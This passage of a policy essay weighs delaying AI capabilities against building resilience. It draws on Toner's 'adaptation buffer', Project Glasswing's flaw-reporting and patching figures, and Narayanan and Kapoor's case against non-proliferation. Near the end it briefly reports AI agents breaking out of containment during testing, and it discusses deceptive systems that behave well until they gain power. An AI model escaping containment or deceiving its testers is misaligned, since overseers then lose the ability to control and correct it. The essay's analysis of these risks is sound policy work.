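The lack of a clear deadline makes d hard to estimate. The point of no return could be decades away, in which case waiting would do little harm. It could also have passed already, and then acting would achieve little. Uncertainty alone therefore doesn't show that governments should act now. Barnett's case is strongest for cheap measures, such as checking where chips are. The servers for this might cost at most $12.5 million a year, which even a sceptic could accept if the checks didn't drive customers away.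 His case is weaker for restrictions on research, which could do a lot of damage if they turned out to be unnecessary.

### Using the delay to prepare

Controls that only delay an actor can still be worth having if somebody uses the time. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* calls the lag between the best models and the widely available ones an "adaptation buffer". During this period, people know what criminals and terrorists will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare for it.

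Toner thinks it is a mistake to try to indefinitely prevent a fixed level of capability from spreading, because its cost keeps falling. She compares AI to an imaginary world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anybody with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She is more hopeful about controls meant to limit how many actors can build the most advanced systems, because those systems still need enormous computing clusters.

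The buffer gets longer if developers delay the wide release of a capability or researchers predict it sooner. If people see a capability coming W months before the first model has it, and it becomes widely available L months after that, defenders have W + L months to prepare. With a five-month lag, a year's warning would increase their time from five months to 17, without any new control on chips or models.

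For cybersecurity, Toner suggests training the people who run critical infrastructure and building the best models into defensive software before attackers have equivalents. For biological threats, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing vaccines that work against many viruses and stockpiling protective equipment. She offers these as a non-expert's examples. The measures need very different amounts of time. A software company can send out an update in a day, but a new vaccine takes much longer to develop, test and manufacture.

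### What defenders did with a head start

Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, was a large trial of this idea. Some participants made good use of the early access. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model. Mozilla could fix the flaws itself because it controls Firefox's code.

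Progress was slower in open-source software, much of which depends on volunteers. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had patched 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but this presumably counts only patched flaws. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

The backlog then grew. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records 1,596 reported flaws of all severities and 97 patches by 22 May. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of 629 patches. Between those dates, maintainers patched about 100 flaws a month, while Anthropic reported more than 600. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to patch the remaining 4,458, even if Anthropic reported no more. The real backlog may be smaller,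 since some of the reports are wrong and Anthropic may not know about every patch. But Anthropic had found almost 38,000 possible flaws in total, and outside experts had reviewed only one in six.

VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, reports worse results. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in early September. It is not clear why this count is so much lower than Anthropic's 629. An extra month of delay allows time for about 100 repairs to open-source programs on Anthropic's figures, but only about eight on VulnCheck's recent figures. Neither estimate includes repairs that companies make to their own software.

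Anthropic says that 94.2% of the findings its outside experts reviewed were real flaws. But it sent most of its reports (3,225) directly to maintainers without that review. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes what happened at curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, had examined 34 of the 45 reports he received. Nineteen weren't vulnerabilities, and he had confirmed six as low severity. Sending unchecked reports speeds up disclosure, but it adds work for maintainers, who are already the bottleneck in repairs.

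Outsiders can't yet judge how dangerous most of the flaws are. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objects that Anthropic asks people to trust it without releasing details. Anthropic has a good reason to wait, since describing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. It publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding so that people can later check that it hasn't changed the details, but the fingerprint doesn't show whether the flaw is serious.

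### Getting repairs onto people's computers

A patch protects a system only once it is installed. On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language that many websites use, released a fix for a serious flaw. IPinfo's *Hosting Companies Patched PHP2Shell in Two Days. Most Cloud Servers Didn't* reports on almost 88,000 websites that had not yet installed the fix. Where a hosting company installed updates for its customers, 96% of sites had the fix within two days. Where owners had to install it themselves, 13% had it within two days and 23% after two weeks, though some may have installed it in a way that IPinfo couldn't see. Five days after the fix came out, the US government listed the flaw as one that attackers were using.

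Similarly, ServiceNow, which makes software for managing large organisations, learned of a critical flaw on 1 April and protected the systems it hosts almost immediately. Customers who run the software on their own machines did not get a fix until 13 July. SC Media's *Critical ServiceNow AI flaw exploited days after patch release* reports that researchers confirmed attacks four days later.

Patches can help attackers, who compare the old and new code to find the flaw. AI speeds this up, so a programme that produces many patches protects people who update quickly but may increase the danger to those who don't. Rushed updates also carry risks. IPinfo mentions an outage of an internal National Security Agency network that lasted for days, during which patching kept some systems from restarting.

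Most organisations are slow to patch software flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* gives a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to use, based on data from before Mythos. For serious flaws that attackers did use, they started an average of three days after disclosure, according to figures from the security company Rapid7 in Help Net Security's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026).

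These figures give a rough idea of whether the Glasswing head start was long enough. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 about 145 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Suppose Anthropic reported a flaw on the first day, the maintainers took two weeks to patch it, and half of users installed the patch within another 87 days. Half of users would have the patch by day 101, well before GLM-5.3's release. But if three months passed before an expert reviewed the flaw, half of users would still be exposed on day 191, more than six weeks after the release.

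Public bodies would do much worse. Help Net Security's *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* (2026) reports that public bodies surveyed by the security company Detectify resolved only 8.3% of serious flaws within 90 days. Often the affected system belongs to another department or can't go offline without disrupting a service, and a few more months of secrecy would not solve those problems.

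### The case for resilience first

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should prioritise resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They reject non-proliferation, which tries to limit how many actors have powerful AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that non-proliferation is infeasible because the necessary knowledge is already widespread, rich organisations can afford the training, and costs keep falling.

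They also argue that non-proliferation makes society more brittle. If everyone relies on a few companies' models, one flaw can affect them all, just as computer worms in the 2000s spread widely because so many people used Microsoft Windows. Non-proliferation also leaves society with one main defence. Suppose that a control on AI stops 95% of attacks, while three independent defences elsewhere each stop 70%. Together, the three stop 97.3%. If one of them fails, the other two still stop 91%, but if the control on AI fails and there is no other defence, every attack succeeds.

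A society could have all four defences, which together would stop 99.9% of attacks. The argument against non-proliferation is therefore strongest if controls take money and attention away from other defences. They may, but in Project Glasswing, Anthropic both restricted the model and used the time to look for flaws.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe four kinds of resilience policy. Governments can protect institutions such as the free press, build technical expertise, and prepare specific defences such as early-warning systems. They can also spread AI more widely, for example by encouraging open models. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that this last policy could make a superintelligence harder to control. They cautiously recommend it for now and want governments to be ready to change course, but governments couldn't recall models that people had already downloaded.

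They would also reject the calculation of whether the benefits of early action outweigh its downsides. They think nobody has a sound basis for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe, because there are no comparable past events and no precise models. They prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong. Some of Barnett's proposals fit that description, and both sides support incident reporting and whistleblower protections.

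In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that society has coped with powerful hacking tools before. Programs called fuzzers, which bombard software with unusual inputs to make it fail, have long found flaws faster than people can. They were freely available, and defenders adopted them. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that such transitions were painful. When the internet was new, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites. The two expect AI to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk, and accept that restricting access might help for a short time.

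Their most serious concession is that governments have been bad at building resilience. Building resilience takes money, legislation and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a company with one order. Detectify's results support this. If public bodies leave most known flaws open for months, relying on resilience may be no more realistic than controlling every chip.

### When there is nothing to patch

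Some dangers, such as a new pathogen, may have no adequate defence. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that a biological attack takes several steps, and that defenders can interfere with the later ones by tracking dangerous materials and screening DNA orders. These measures work against attackers who need suppliers, but they would work less well if an AI system could show attackers how to do without the controlled materials. They also can't guarantee that every attack fails.

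Toner warns that her strategy might not be enough. The buffer could be too short, or someone could find a technique that suddenly makes already released models much better at hacking. She also says her argument doesn't cover AI systems that escape human control.

Such a system could first cause harm inside the company that built it, before spreading to other developers, so L would be zero and defenders would have only whatever warning they got before training. Restrictions on copying or publishing the model would come too late if it had already escaped. A control on training could still help if it gave researchers time to learn how to build the system safely.

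Narayanan and Kapoor consider this danger speculative. They expect organisations to test AI systems on less important tasks before trusting them with consequential ones, and a system that behaved badly would fail those tests. A deceptive system might behave well until it had more power, but they regard deception as an engineering problem that better tools can help solve.

Delaying a model's public release can't prevent accidents during the developer's own tests. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the Moody's report documents cases in which AI agents broke out of containment during testing at OpenAI and Anthropic. These incidents were far from catastrophic, and they don't show that either company was about to lose control permanently.

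### The facts that decide the choice

How useful a delay is depends on how long it lasts, how long defenders need, and whether attackers or defenders gain more from the same model.

The fastest route to a capability determines the length of the delay. A group with 16 H100s might have to wait more than four years before it could train a model like Grok 4. But if somebody publishes the weights of an equally capable model after five months, stricter limits on the group's chips won't lengthen the delay. Governments that want a delay of years rather than months therefore have to restrict the release of weights as well as training, and prevent the weights from being stolen.

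The time defenders need varies much more. A hosting company can protect almost all its customers in two days, so the present lag gives it ample time. A hospital with old equipment may need years. It needs money, staff and new systems, and a longer delay helps only if those arrive before the delay ends.

The balance between attackers and defenders is the hardest of the three to measure. Defenders can often examine their own code, and can use a model before attackers do if its developer gives them early access. But they have to protect many systems, and an attacker may need only one opening. IT Brew's *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare* (2026) reports that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, concluded in April 2026 that attackers would benefit disproportionately because organisations' patching wasn't built for such fast attacks.

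The wave of attacks has not come so far. Rapid7 found that AI played an operational part in only 8% of the threat reports it tracked from July to September 2026, and VulnCheck knew of attacks on two of the 442 published flaws it credits to Anthropic. This is mildly encouraging for defenders. However, Moody's analysts think that high computing costs and restricted access to the best models help hold attackers back, and GLM-5.3's weights came out only in the second half of Rapid7's three months. Rapid7's low figure may therefore partly reflect the delay itself, and results from the first full year after that release will be a better guide.
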